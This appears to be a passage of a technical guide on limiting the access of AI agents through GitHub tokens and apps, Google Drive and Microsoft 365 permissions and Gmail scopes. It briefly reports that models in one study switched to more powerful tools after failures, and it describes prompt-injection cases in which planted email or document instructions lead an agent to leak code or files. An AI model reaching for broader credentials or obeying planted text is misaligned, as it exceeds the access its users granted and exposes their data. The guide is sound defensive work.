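Limiting the token to selected repositories would not have helped if the user had selected both the public and the private ones, because the attack needs only a token that can read private data and write somewhere public. In that case, removing write access would have protected the user better. An agent that reviews issues needs permission to read issues but not to open pull requests.

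In the contract task, limiting the GitHub token to one repository protects the user's other code. But instructions planted in the client's email could still make the agent copy code from that repository into its reply, and no GitHub setting can prevent this.

### Tasks that still require a classic token

GitHub listed what fine-grained tokens couldn't do when it released them in preview in 2022, and again when they became generally available in 2025. The table compares those lists with the main gaps listed in GitHub's documentation in July 2026.

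| Use | Preview, 2022 | General availability, 2025 | Documentation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphQL, GitHub's alternative to its standard REST API | Gap | Not listed | Not listed |
| Several organisations with one token | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Public repositories where the user is not a member | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Repositories where the user is an outside collaborator | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Managing an enterprise, which groups several organisations | Gap | Gap | Not listed |
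| Internal repositories elsewhere in the user's enterprise | Gap | Gap | Not listed |
| Packages | Not named | Gap | Gap |
| Checks, which report test results | Not named | Gap | Gap |
| Projects that belong to a user account | Not named | Not named | Gap |

Most of the gaps from 2025 remained in 2026. GitHub lists only the major gaps, so a use that is no longer listed may still not work completely. When planning a task, it is best to check the reference entry for each operation, which shows whether the operation accepts fine-grained tokens and which permissions it needs.

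Several of these gaps affect people who work on code they don't own. Suppose the user in the contract task is a freelancer, and the repository belongs to a client's organisation that has added the freelancer as an outside collaborator. Only a classic personal access token works there, and it also gives access to the freelancer's repositories for every other client. The client could avoid this by installing a GitHub App for the agent.

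The lack of a single token that covers several organisations is less of a problem. Using a separate token for each organisation is inconvenient, but a thief who steals one can't use it to access the other organisations.

### GitHub Apps and their installation tokens

GitHub Apps use the same permissions as fine-grained tokens, but the program behind an installed app can request a new, narrower token for each job. The request for the contract task would look like this:

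```
POST /app/installations/INSTALLATION_ID/access_tokens

{
  "repositories": ["client-site"],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write"
  }
}
```

The reply contains the token, its expiry time and the access it grants. If the program doesn't specify repositories, the agent's token covers every repository in the installation, and if it doesn't specify permissions, the token has all of the app's permissions.

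The agent should receive the token but not the app's private key, because anyone with the key can request another token with all the app's permissions. A small program outside the agent can keep the key, choose the repository for the job and give the agent the token.

On 2 October 2026, GitHub finished moving installation tokens to a new format, which lengthened them from 40 characters to about 520 (GitHub, 2026). The tokens still last one hour and have the same permissions and repository limits, but the new length can break older software that expects 40 characters.

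An app can also use the consent flow to get a token that lets it act as a user. Until now, developers have been able to choose user tokens that never expire. According to oaoage's *GitHub* (2026), a Japanese news summary of GitHub's announcement, user tokens for apps registered from 5 January 2027 will all last eight hours, and the app can renew them without asking the user to sign in again. The rule also applies to new OAuth apps. Tokens issued before that date will keep working as they do now.

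A short lifetime is most useful when nobody notices that a token has leaked, because someone who notices can cancel it. Anyone who finds an exposed personal access token can send it to GitHub, which revokes it and records the event in the owner's security log. In March 2026 GitHub (2026) extended this service to OAuth app tokens and to the user tokens and refresh tokens of GitHub Apps. The service doesn't accept installation tokens, so an exposed one may work until it expires after an hour, unless the app's owner acts.

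### The October 2026 changes

In October 2026, GitHub released several changes meant to move automated work away from classic personal access tokens. *GitHub Narrows App Permissions to Pull Teams Off Classic PATs* (Smith, 2026) presents them as more ways to limit an automated job to the access it needs.

GitHub (2026) introduced the `repository_creation` permission for both apps and fine-grained tokens. It lets an agent create repositories without the repository administration permission, which was previously required and also allows software to delete repositories or transfer them to someone else.

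The other, `installation_repositories`, lets software add a repository to an app's installation or remove it. Until October this took a token with the `repo` scope. The permission suits a company's own management software, but an agent should rarely have it. An agent that acts as an app with this permission on a repository can open that repository to any app installed in the organisation. (If the token acts as a user, that user must also be an organisation owner or an administrator of the repository.)

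GitHub also now lets repository administrators add an app to their repository even if the app asks for access to the organisation as a whole, as long as an organisation owner has already approved and installed it. Previously, administrators could not add such apps. GitHub reasons that the app already has its organisation-level access, so adding a repository doesn't increase it. That is correct, but the app gains access to another repository without an organisation owner reviewing the addition. If the app belongs to an agent and its program requests tokens without naming repositories, the agent's next token will include the new repository. Organisations can still reserve this decision for owners.

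Developers who had turned off expiry for their app's user tokens can now bring back short-lived tokens gradually by requesting a scope called `offline_access`, instead of switching every user at once.

GitHub made enterprise installations generally available on 23 October (GitHub, 2026). An administrator can now install an app on the enterprise itself, with separate permissions for tasks such as managing two-factor authentication, lists of allowed network addresses and repository rules. Companies can use such an app for administrative scripts that used to depend on a classic token. The change matters little for an agent that edits code, because that agent should have none of these permissions.

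### Whether classic tokens still work

Classic tokens still work, and GitHub still documents how to create them, but it recommends fine-grained tokens wherever possible. In 2025, GitHub said its goal was to let organisations eventually disable classic tokens for their own resources.

Organisations can already block classic personal access tokens. Any request for the organisation's resources using a classic token then returns an error, although the token still works elsewhere. Enterprise owners can set the same policy for all their organisations. If an organisation uses single sign-on, in which employees log in through a central company account, the user must also authorize each classic token for that organisation.

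If an organisation blocks classic tokens, outside collaborators have no personal access token they can use on its repositories. An organisation that works with freelancers should therefore provide an approved app before it turns on the block. Organisations can also block fine-grained tokens, which leaves apps as the usual choice.

GitHub automatically removes any personal access token that hasn't been used for a year. This rule doesn't remove a token that an old script still uses every night.

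### A token for the contract task

If the organisation can install an app, an installation token is the best choice for the repository part of the task, because it expires within an hour and GitHub attributes the change to the agent. A person working alone may not want to register an app and look after its key just to change one line of code, and can reasonably use a fine-grained token limited to the one repository, with a one-day expiry. Both tokens need the same permissions.

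| Permission | Level | Use in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Read | GitHub adds this automatically to any token with repository permissions |
| Contents | Write | Read the file, create a branch and commit the new line |
| Pull requests | Write | Open the pull request |

This is a large improvement on `repo`. The agent can't see the user's other private repositories, manage collaborators, add webhooks or change the repository's settings. But it can do much more within the one repository than the task requires.

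| | What the task needs | What the token allows |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Read a file, create a branch, commit, open a pull request | Also merging pull requests, pushing straight to the main branch and deleting files |
| Objects | One file, one new branch, one pull request | Nearly every file, and every branch and pull request, in the repository |
| Arguments | The new text of one line | Any text, in any number of files |
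| Time | Until the pull request is open | An hour for the app's token, a day for the personal one |

The task uses only one operation from GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests*, the one that opens a pull request. The two write permissions also cover at least seven others. The agent can list pull requests, see which files each one changes, check whether it has been merged and bring its branch up to date. It can also merge a pull request immediately, or start a merge in the background and look up the result.

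Merging is the most serious of these because it can put a change into effect before anyone has reviewed it. GitHub requires the Contents permission to merge, not the Pull requests permission. This makes technical sense, since a merge adds commits to a branch, as a push does. But it means that withholding a permission can't stop an agent from merging its own change without also stopping it from committing that change.

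A fork, a separate copy of the repository, might avoid the problem. The agent would have one token that can write code only in the fork, and another that can open pull requests on the original but not write code there. Neither could merge into the original. GitHub's published permissions suggest this should work, but it needs testing. Earthcomputer, a user of the translation tool Weblate, reported in December 2024 that GitHub refused a pull request through a fork even though the fine-grained token had write permission for code, pull requests and administration.

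The agent may also be able to act indirectly, through the automated tests that many repositories run on every push. If it changes a test or build script, those systems will run its version, possibly with passwords or tokens that the agent doesn't have. GitHub guards against the most direct form of this by requiring a separate Workflows permission to change files in the `.github/workflows` directory, which define the automated jobs, as it explains in its guide to app permissions. The contract task doesn't need that permission. But the scripts that those jobs run are usually elsewhere in the repository, where the Contents permission is enough to change them.

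### Limiting the agent to a branch, a file or a pull request

A GitHub token can't be limited to a single branch or pull request, because the form for creating a token only has fields for repositories and permissions.

File paths are a partial exception. Besides the special treatment of workflow files, GitHub Apps have a permission called `single_file`, which covers one file and suits an app that maintains its own settings file. The developer sets the path when registering the app, so a program can't pick a different file for each job. Fine-grained tokens don't offer this permission. It also doesn't let an agent create a branch, because that requires the Contents permission, which gives access to the other files too.

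Branch rules, which are repository settings that GitHub checks in addition to the token, can provide some of the missing limits. An administrator can protect the main branch by requiring a review before anyone merges into it, and can also restrict who may push to it. actions-cool's *Accept a repository invitation*, a copy of GitHub's API reference, describes a list of up to 100 users, teams and apps with push access to a protected branch. If the agent's app isn't on the list, it can still create its own branch, commit the line and open the pull request, but it can't push to the main branch or merge into it.

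Restricting who may push to the main branch works much better when the agent uses an app than when it uses a personal access token. The list of who may push contains accounts, not tokens, so an agent with a user's token may push if the user may. To stop the agent from pushing, an administrator would have to remove the user from the list.

The type of credential also affects who can approve the agent's work, because GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. If the agent opens a pull request with the user's personal token, it counts as the user's, and a colleague has to approve it. If the agent uses an app, the user can approve the pull request, which is probably what the user had in mind. With a personal token that can write to pull requests, the agent could also approve a colleague's change in the user's name.

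Branch rules protect only the branches they apply to, so if only the main branch is protected, the agent can still overwrite a colleague's unfinished work on another branch. An agent with the repository administration permission could also change the rules, which is one more reason never to give it that permission. To limit the agent to one file and one line, the user needs a check outside GitHub's tokens, such as a proxy that inspects each call.

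### How a token that is too narrow fails

One way to find the right permissions is to start with too few and add what's missing when a call fails, though the error doesn't always make the cause obvious.

Classic tokens are the easiest to check because GitHub's replies list the token's scopes in the `X-OAuth-Scopes` header and the scopes the operation accepts in `X-Accepted-OAuth-Scopes`. Replies to fine-grained tokens don't include the first header, so software that relies on it may wrongly treat a valid token as having no access. Review Board, a code review tool, had this problem and solved it by trying an operation that requires the right permissions and checking whether it works (Review Board, *Support GitHub fine-grained PATs*, 2026).

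When an app lacks a permission, GitHub's reply includes a different header, `X-Accepted-GitHub-Permissions`, which lists the permissions the operation needs. Some operations need several permissions. If an operation accepts any one of several, the developer should choose with all of the task's operations in mind, as with scopes.

| Reply | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 403, "Resource not accessible by personal access token" | The fine-grained token lacks a permission, or GitHub doesn't support this use |
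| 403 with a classic token | The token lacks a scope, or the organisation blocks classic tokens |
| 401 from GraphQL | The app lacks a permission, or the token is invalid |
| 404 for a private repository that exists | The user didn't select the repository, or the token is still waiting for approval |
| 405 when merging | The pull request can't be merged, for example because of a branch rule |

GitHub often returns a 404 "Not Found" error for private repositories that a token can't access, to avoid revealing that they exist. An agent that gets this error may tell the user that the repository doesn't exist, and the user could waste time looking for a spelling mistake.

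According to GitHub's documentation, a 403 from the REST API and a 401 from the GraphQL API can both mean that an app lacks a required permission. A developer who expects a 401 to mean an expired token might keep requesting new tokens that lack the same permission.

The agent should not try to solve these errors by itself. The models in Yang and colleagues' tests often switched to more powerful tools after an ordinary one failed. If the agent's computer also holds the user's classic token, perhaps in a settings file, the agent could find it and carry on with far more access. The narrow token should be the only one the agent can reach, and a person should decide whether to add a permission.

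### Comparison with GitLab and npm

GitLab, another code-hosting service, made fine-grained tokens generally available in version 19.2. GitLab's *Limit credential exposure with fine-grained personal access tokens* (2026) reports that they work with the whole REST API but not yet with all of GraphQL. Older tokens with broad scopes such as `api` still work, as they do on GitHub. GitLab's *Fine-grained access tokens* describes a setting that requires users to create fine-grained tokens.

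GitLab's tokens can be limited to a project, its equivalent of a repository, or to a group of projects. *Fine-grained permissions for Git and other operations* notes that a token for a group also works on the projects in it, so an agent that needs one project should get a token for that project alone. By default, a GitLab token can last no more than 365 days, according to GitLab's *Fine-grained permissions for personal access tokens*, whereas GitHub allows unlimited lifetimes unless a policy forbids them. If users don't enter an expiry date, GitLab sets it to 365 days, which is far too long for a task that takes minutes.

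npm, the GitHub-owned registry from which developers download JavaScript packages, is introducing a limit that would suit the contract task better. From January 2027 its granular access tokens will no longer be able to publish a package directly. They will be able to read private packages and to stage a new version, which becomes public only after a person approves it with two-factor authentication, as reported in The Hacker News' *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk* (2026). An agent with such a token could prepare a release but couldn't complete it.

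A GitHub permission equivalent to npm's would let an agent commit to a new branch and open a pull request, but not merge it. Repository administrators can get close to this with an app and a protected main branch, but they have to set it up in each repository or through a wider policy. On npm, the limit will be part of the token, so it will apply even if the package's owner hasn't configured anything.

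## Giving an agent access to files in Google Drive and Microsoft 365

The contract task also asks the agent to save the email's attachment in one project folder. If the folder is in Google Drive, the agent can use a scope for the whole drive or a much narrower one that covers only files the agent created or the user opened with it. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can limit the agent to the folder, but an ordinary user usually can't.

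### Google's whole-drive scopes and `drive.file`

Google writes each scope as a long web address, which developers shorten to the last part. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, a help page for developers whose apps are under review, describes these scopes for files:

| Scope | What it covers | Google's class |
|---|---|---|
| `drive` | Every file: view, upload, download, delete, share and reorganise | Restricted |
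| `drive.readonly` | Every file: view, download and see who shares it | Restricted |
| `drive.metadata.readonly` | Titles, descriptions, folder structure, and the people the user shares files with | Restricted |
| `drive.file` | Files and folders that the user opens or creates with the app | Non-sensitive |
| `drive.appdata` | The app's own configuration data | Non-sensitive |

The `drive.readonly` scope stops an agent from changing files but lets it read every file in the user's Drive. The agent can't damage the user's tax records, but an attacker could still plant instructions that make it read them and send them out through another service.

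`drive.file` limits which files an app can access, but allows most operations on them. It works with every type of resource in the Drive API, so an app can edit, share or delete the files it covers. Google lists no read-only version, so an agent asked to summarise one file can also change it. `drive.readonly` would prevent changes but let the agent read every file in the user's Drive, so neither scope is strictly narrower than the other. `drive.file` is usually the better choice for this task, because a mistake or an attack then affects one file the user knows about.

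### How a file comes under `drive.file`

A file can come under the scope in three ways:

- The app creates the file.
- The user opens the file with the app, through the "Open with" menu in Drive.
- The user selects the file in the Google Picker, a file-selection window that Google runs.

Web apps load the picker as a JavaScript component. For an agent on a desktop computer, Google describes a version that forms part of the authorization code flow:

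1. The agent opens the user's browser at Google's consent address. It requests `drive.file` and adds the parameter `trigger_onepick=true`. Further parameters can restrict the view to certain file types or named files, or let the user select several files or a folder.
2. The user signs in and agrees to the access.
3. The picker shows the user's drive, and the user selects a file.
4. Google sends the browser back to the agent's registered address with an authorization code and the identifiers of the selected files.
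5. The agent exchanges the code for a token and uses the identifiers to call the Drive API.

This version accepts no scope other than `drive.file`, so an agent that needs mail access as well has to ask for it separately.

The agent never receives the list of files that the user browses. In the forum discussion *drive.file scope* (Wells, 2019), Eric Koleda, answering for Google, explained that the picker relies on the user's own Google sign-in as well as the app's token. If the token were enough, a developer could imitate the picker's requests and reach files the user hadn't selected. This safeguard depends on a person using the browser, since an agent that controls a browser where the user is signed in could click "Select" itself.

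Access under `drive.file` also accumulates. Steven Bazyl wrote in the same discussion that the authorization belongs to the app's project, not to a particular token, so every new token covers all the files the user has authorized so far. Google currently instructs apps to get a new token to reach files the user granted earlier, which is consistent with this. An agent that has done fifty jobs for one user may therefore start the next with access to the files from all fifty. GitHub lets an installed app request a token that covers one repository, but the Google Picker only adds files. A developer who wants to keep two agents' files apart may need to register the agents as separate projects.

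### What listing, searching and selecting a folder return

If an app has only the `drive.file` scope, files it can't access appear not to exist. Rodriguez (2019) tested the scope with a script in *How to limit the scope to access Google Drive*. The script could create files and folders anywhere, but its listing returned only folders it had created. When it tried to update or remove anyone else's file, it got the error "File not found". A search under `drive.file` therefore covers only files the app can already access.

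Koleda said in 2019 that when a user picks a folder, an app with only the `drive.file` scope doesn't get access to the files inside it. Many developers assumed it did after Google (2013) showed them how to let users pick a folder for saving new files, which Google noted requires only `drive.file`. A developer quoted in coderapp's *Selecting a folder in the Google Picker with the drive.file scope*, a copy of a question from a programmers' help site, ran into this limit and asked whether Google intended it, since the user was clearly trying to share the contents.

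Google's current guide to the picker explains how to let users select folders but doesn't mention the files in them. The consent text that Rodriguez copied in 2019 mentioned viewing and deleting folder contents. Before assuming that access to a folder does or doesn't include its files, a developer should pick a folder that holds an old file and check what the app can do with that file.

### How Google steers developers towards `drive.file`

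In 2018 Google began Project Strobe, a review of outside developers' access to its users' data. New rules followed for Gmail that October and for Drive in 2019. According to Li's *Google Drive limiting third-party access to user data*, Google recommended that apps holding restricted scopes move to `drive.file` and the picker. Apps that couldn't move, such as backup programs, had to prepare for a separate verification that would start in early 2020. The rules mainly targeted consumer apps, and they exempted business accounts and apps that a company built for its own staff.

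Today a developer who wants a restricted scope must explain to Google's reviewers why the app needs it and have an outside assessor check the app's security every year. `drive.file` requires neither. The cost matters to small developers. In *Google Picker after drive.readonly goes restricted* (Grear, 2021), the maker of a free add-on that read all the files in a folder wrote that paying thousands for outside verification was out of the question.

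Reviewers also email developers to ask them to narrow their requests. In one such email from May 2025, posted in a public forum as *Private message regarding* (API OAuth Dev Verification, 2025), the reviewer recommends `drive.file` and asks the developer to confirm the change or explain why the app can't work with it. A preference about the app's interface, or a limitation in the programming library it uses, is not a sufficient reason by itself. On its help page, Google tells developers to replace `drive` with `drive.file` in their code and says this should work even without the picker. That is true of an app that handles only its own files, but any other app will start getting "File not found" errors.

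Google's written policy is looser than these emails suggest. Its Drive API terms allow restricted scopes for synchronisation and backup, reporting and security tools, and "productivity and educational applications", which include task management, note taking and communication within a workgroup. Much office software fits that last category, so approval probably depends a good deal on how a reviewer judges the developer's explanation.

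People who set up an agent for private use don't face this pressure. Google's *Configure the Drive MCP server* describes a personal mode, in which the user registers a client that works only for their own account and doesn't need verification. They can give an agent access to the whole drive in a few minutes without justifying it to a reviewer.

### Why many integrations still ask for the whole drive

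Developers request `drive` partly for technical reasons and partly out of habit. *Google Drive builtin app verification*, a discussion between two makers of command-line software, has examples of both. One works on DVC, a tool for managing data files, which Google had asked to go through verification again or move to `drive.file`. The other is Nick, of rclone, a program that copies files to and from online storage.

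Both programs run in a text terminal and cannot display a picker. The DVC developer told Google this, and that the program sometimes had to open existing files, but the reviewers accepted neither reason as sufficient. Rclone offers `drive.file` as an option, which limits the program to files it created. Nick considered this an advantage for people who back up data from elsewhere to Drive, because the backup program cannot access anything already there.

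The lack of a file picker is now a weaker reason for a command-line program to request broad access. Google's picker for desktop apps opens in the user's regular browser, where command-line programs already send users to sign in. The obstacle remains for a program that runs overnight on a server, because nobody is present to select files.

In *Support Google Drive Integration Using Restricted drive.file OAuth Scope*, a customer of Asana, a project management software company, asks it to stop requesting the `drive` scope. The customer's organisation blocks any app that requests this scope, so several teams that want the integration can't use it. Attaching a Drive file to a task doesn't require access to the whole drive, and Google lists linking documents to a project management task as one of the picker's main uses. Asana might need broader access for other features, but it could request it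 only from customers who use them.

The table sorts the usual reasons by whether `drive.file` would do the job.

| What the app does | Is `drive.file` enough? |
|---|---|
| Attaches a chosen file to a task or message | Yes, with the picker |
| Saves new files to Drive | Yes |
| Backs up data from elsewhere to Drive | Yes |
| Backs up or synchronises a whole drive | No. The user would have to select every file, and would miss files that other apps create later |
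| Searches the whole drive | No |
| Shows existing files in a browser of its own design | No, but Google's picker can often replace it |

Synchronisation and search are therefore good technical reasons to request broad access, but they don't explain most of the broad requests. Philip Shteyn of Offroad, a security company that audited apps in Google's and GitHub's marketplaces, told Help Net Security (*OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish*) that a narrower Google scope often exists but the app doesn't use it. Cases in which Google offers nothing narrow enough were less common, he said.

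Tools made for agents can also request too much access. Workato's *Google Drive MCP server*, from a company that connects business software, requests `drive` and `drive.readonly` by default, in addition to any scopes the customer selects. The `drive` scope already includes the access that `drive.readonly` gives, and a customer who selects fewer scopes still grants access to the whole drive.

### When the agent has to find the file

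A picker works well for someone who knows which file to share. But people often give agents vaguer tasks, such as finding the latest version of a contract and checking its payment terms. The agent needs access to the drive to find that file, so it can't start by asking for access to the file alone.

Google's own MCP server for Drive gives the agent enough read access to search. It requests `drive.readonly` and `drive.file` together, so the agent can read every file the user can, but can change only files that it created or that the user opened with it. In Google's example, the user asks for a summary of a file called "Marketing Plan", and the agent finds it with a search tool and then reads it. The search can match titles, full text, owners, folders and dates, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*.

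This pair of scopes is much better than `drive` because it protects most files from damage. The agent can still read those files, which is the greater danger when it also handles mail from outside. The search can also return files that other people have shared with the user, so a stranger could share a document containing planted instructions and wait for the agent to find it.

Google's Drive MCP server prompts a person to approve sensitive steps, such as sharing a file, moving one to the trash or reading shared data. Google's *Drive MCP file eligibility* describes further rules that can keep particular files away from agents, including some that a company sets to prevent data loss. The server applies these checks, but the token carries ordinary Drive scopes, so software that obtained the token might be able to avoid the checks by calling the Drive API directly.

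Users can also easily lose the limit on writing by connecting Google's separate servers for Docs, Sheets or Slides. For these, Google lists the same two scopes plus `documents`, `spreadsheets` or `presentations`. The added scope allows editing of all the user's files of that type. Someone who connects the Docs server so an agent can tidy one report also gives it write access to all their other documents.

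If the user can point to the file, the agent doesn't need to search for it. Google (2024) announced a way to open the web picker on particular files, for cases such as a chat in which the user has supplied a link. The desktop picker has an equivalent parameter, `file_ids`. The user still has to confirm the selection, so an agent can't open a file just because it knows the identifier. However, the user can confirm with a single click instead of browsing through folders.

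When nobody has identified the file an agent needs, a developer could separate finding it from reading it. A small program with `drive.metadata.readonly` would search the titles and suggest a few candidates, and the picker would then open on those. The agent would receive `drive.file` access to the file the user confirms and never see the contents of the others. However, titles can be misleading, the metadata scope is itself restricted, and file names and lists of collaborators can reveal a lot. This approach would suit a task that needs two or three files better than a review of several hundred contracts.

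An agent that relies on `drive.file` needs to handle missing files carefully. Arcade's *Google Drive*, the manual for a set of agent tools that use this scope, tells developers to use `drive.readonly` or `drive` if they need broader access. When one of the tools can't read a file, it returns the same reason whether the user hasn't granted the file to the app, the file doesn't exist, or the user's own account can't open it. Arcade separately lists the files that the user could still grant. An agent should offer the picker for those files before reporting that a file is missing, and should not request access to the whole drive in response.

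### Editing without being able to delete

In 2026 Help Net Security reported that Google has no scope for editing Docs, Sheets or Calendar that excludes deletion, a gap Offroad had identified in an audit. According to the report, an app that has to write to one spreadsheet must therefore accept a scope that lets it delete every spreadsheet the user can reach.

With the `drive.file` scope, an app can write to one spreadsheet without having access to the others. The broader `spreadsheets` and `documents` scopes seem to allow less deletion than their names and consent texts suggest. To delete a file permanently, an app must call a Drive API method for which Google accepts only `drive`, `drive.appdata` or `drive.file`, so an app that holds only `spreadsheets` or `documents` should get an error. It could still erase everything in a file, because removing text is a form of editing, and that may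 be as bad as deleting the file.

For files, then, the choice looks like this:

| | `documents` | `drive.file` |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents | All that the user can edit | Those the user picked or the app created |
| Edit or empty a document | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the file permanently | No, by Google's reference page | Yes, if the user owns it |

Google has no scope that lets an agent edit selected files without also letting it delete them. Until Google adds one, `drive.file` is the safer of the two scopes for most tasks, because recovering one lost file is easier than undoing unwanted changes to hundreds.

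File ownership can prevent an agent from permanently deleting a document, whichever scope the agent holds. The delete method works only if the user owns the file or, in a shared drive, has the organiser role on the parent folder. An agent acting for someone who can only edit a colleague's document therefore can't permanently delete it. This arrangement may be worth setting up for an important document.

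The criticism is stronger for Calendar, where the scope for editing events also covers deleting them and Google has no picker for single events.

### Microsoft's permissions for selected sites, lists and files

Microsoft 365 keeps a user's own files in OneDrive and shared files in the document libraries of SharePoint sites. The ordinary permissions in the Microsoft Graph API are broad. Microsoft describes `Files.ReadWrite` as covering the signed-in user's OneDrive, and `Files.ReadWrite.All` as also covering files that others have shared. A narrower permission, `Files.ReadWrite.AppFolder`, limits an app to its own folder, but it works only with personal accounts.

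Companies can use a second group of permissions, whose names end in `Selected`. At first the group had only `Sites.Selected`, which limits an app to chosen sites. That can still be a lot. michev.info, a blog about administering Microsoft 365, warns that the app gets everything in the site and in any sites below it. Microsoft later added narrower versions:

| Permission | Smallest unit |
|---|---|
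| `Sites.Selected` | A site |
| `Lists.SelectedOperations.Selected` | A list, which can be a document library |
| `ListItems.SelectedOperations.Selected` | A list item, file or folder |
| `Files.SelectedOperations.Selected` | A file or a folder in a library |

Each exists as a delegated and as an application permission. By themselves they grant nothing. Microsoft sets out three steps, and the app has no access if any of them is missing:

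1. An administrator consents to the permission for the app in Entra ID, Microsoft's system for managing accounts.
2. Someone with enough authority assigns the app a role on the particular site, list, folder or file, by a call to Microsoft Graph.
3. The app gets a token that contains the permission.

The call in the second step carries a short message. To let the agent write, it would be:

```
{
  "roles": ["write"],
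  "grantedTo": {
    "application": { "id": "AGENT_APP_ID" }
  }
}
```

The other roles are `read`, `owner` and `fullcontrol`. With `read`, an administrator can let an agent read a single file but not change it, which `drive.file` can't do. Microsoft recommends the delegated version where possible, because the agent then can't access anything the user can't.

The second step requires much broader access than it grants. Software that assigns roles on a site must hold `Sites.FullControl.All`, which covers every site in the organisation. To assign a role on a single file, an owner or full-control role on the list or site containing it is enough, and if the software acts for a user, that user needs sufficient rights too. Like a GitHub App's private key, the credential used to assign roles should stay with a separate program that the agent can't reach.

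With Google Drive's picker, the user chooses a file when a task needs it, and no administrator has to act. In Microsoft 365, an administrator or whoever manages the site has to make that choice in advance, through an API call. A company can reasonably do that for an agent that files invoices in the same folder every day, but it is too slow for a one-off request, so someone will probably grant `Files.ReadWrite.All` instead.

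Microsoft has a permission based on the user's selection, `Files.ReadWrite.Selected`, which lets an app read and write a file for several hours after the user selects it. `drive.file` has no such time limit. But an agent that works through Graph can't use Microsoft's permission. *Files.ReadWrite.Selected*, an entry in a public catalogue of Graph permissions, notes that the permission is a preview, that it works only for file handlers (add-ons that open particular types of file in Office 365), and that apps should not use it to call Graph directly.

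Folders also behave differently in the two services. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026) confirms that an app with access to a folder can reach all the files inside. This lets someone give an agent a project's documents in one step, but the agent will also be able to reach any confidential file added to the folder later.

Assigning a role on a file, folder or list stops that item from inheriting permissions from its parent, and SharePoint limits how many items can have their own permissions. An organisation that planned to assign thousands of individual files to agents could reach that limit, and would do better to group the files in folders.

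Search is as difficult in Microsoft 365 as in Google Drive. Michal Kubis, commenting on a post by Microsoft (2024), reported that Graph's search function doesn't work with `Sites.Selected` alone and needs a permission such as `Files.Read.All` or `Sites.Read.All`. This is one user's experience from 2024, so it is worth testing. If it still holds, an agent with access to one site has to list the site's files and look through them. This is slower than searching, but it keeps the agent out of the rest of the organisation's files.

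### Saving the attachment under each service

For the contract task, the agent has to create one file in one folder. In Google Drive, it can do this with `drive.file` after the user selects the project folder in the picker. In Microsoft 365, an administrator consents to the delegated version of `Files.SelectedOperations.Selected` and assigns the agent the `write` role on the folder.

| | What the task needs | Google: `drive.file`, folder picked | Microsoft: `write` on the folder |
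|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Create a file | Also editing, sharing and deleting | Also reading and editing |
| Objects | The project folder | The folder, files the agent created, and files the user opened or picked for it earlier | The folder and every file in it |
| Arguments | The attachment, unaltered, and a file name | Any content and any name | Any content and any name |
| Time | Once | Until the user withdraws the app's access | Until someone removes the role or the consent |

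Google's version keeps the project's other documents more private, because picking the folder doesn't let the agent read them. But a user who picks the folder just to save one file there may also be letting the agent delete those documents. The delete method accepts `drive.file`, and according to Google's reference page for the method, deleting a folder also deletes everything in it that the user owns. Google's documentation doesn't cover this combination, so it would be safer to test it first on a folder of worthless files.

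The user can avoid the risk by not picking the folder. Instead, the agent can create the file at the top level of the drive, and the user can then drag it into the project folder. The agent keeps access to that one file but doesn't gain access to the folder.

Permission to share files can let an agent leak data from other sources. An agent that can read mail and create files in Drive could follow planted instructions to copy the text of messages into a new file and share it with the attacker. `drive.file` doesn't prevent this because the agent would control access to a file it had just made. Microsoft's `write` role looks safer because managing a file's permissions requires an owner or full-control role on the list or site above it.

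With Microsoft's version, the agent still has more access than it needs, mainly to the rest of the folder. It can read and overwrite every earlier draft of the contract. Microsoft describes the `write` role as reading and modifying a resource but doesn't say whether that includes deleting it, so an administrator should check. The administrator can avoid much of the problem by creating an empty subfolder for incoming files and assigning the role there. The agent can then reach only the files that it saves or colleagues add to the subfolder.

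A user with no administrator to ask has worse options with Microsoft than with Google. On a work account, the realistic choice for an agent that calls Graph is `Files.ReadWrite`, which covers the user's whole OneDrive. On a personal account, `Files.ReadWrite.AppFolder` works well if the user is willing to move the attachment out of the app's folder by hand.

Neither service can check that the saved file matches the attachment the client emailed. The agent could store an altered contract under the original name, and both tokens would allow it. A proxy that holds both the mail and the file credentials could compare the attachment with the file being saved before allowing the upload.

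## Giving an agent access to mail, calendars and chat

The contract task starts with reading one message in the user's mailbox and ends with sending one reply. Unlike `drive.file`, the usual mail permissions in Gmail and Microsoft 365 cover the user's whole mailbox. Google's main exception is a group of scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail beside the message a user is reading.

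### What each Gmail scope allows

Google lists 14 scopes for Gmail, four of them for add-ons. The table shows nine of the other ten and what each would let an agent do beyond what the contract task needs.

| Scope | What it allows | What the task doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| `mail.google.com` | Read, write, send and permanently delete all mail | Erasing the mailbox without leaving copies in the trash |
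| `gmail.modify` | Read, write and send, but not delete permanently | Rearranging the mailbox, and everything listed below for reading and sending |
| `gmail.readonly` | View all messages and settings | Reading everyone else's messages |
| `gmail.metadata` | View labels and headers, but not message bodies | Seeing who writes to the user, and about what |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send | Changing the user's own drafts, writing to anyone |
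| `gmail.send` | Send | Writing to anyone |
| `gmail.insert` | Add messages to the mailbox | Planting a message that seems to come from the client |
| `gmail.settings.basic` | Change settings and filters | Adding a filter that hides the client's next message |
| `gmail.labels` | See and edit labels | Renaming the user's labels |

As with the invented mail service, the narrower grant for the task is a pair of scopes, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`, rather than `gmail.modify` alone.

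Google tells developers to request the `mail.google.com` scope only if their app must delete mail immediately and permanently. But Google's *Restricted Scopes* requires the same scope for any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the older protocols that mail programs share. An agent built on a general-purpose mail library may therefore be able to erase the mailbox even if its developer only wanted it to read mail. The developer can avoid this by using the Gmail API instead.

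Google's sensitivity classes are a poor guide to the harm an agent could do in the user's name, though they make sense as a measure of how much private data an app can see. Google classes `gmail.metadata` as restricted, its strictest class, and `gmail.send` only as sensitive. With `gmail.send` alone, an agent couldn't read messages but could still email the user's customers and ask them to pay their invoices into a new bank account.

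### Limiting an agent to one message in Gmail

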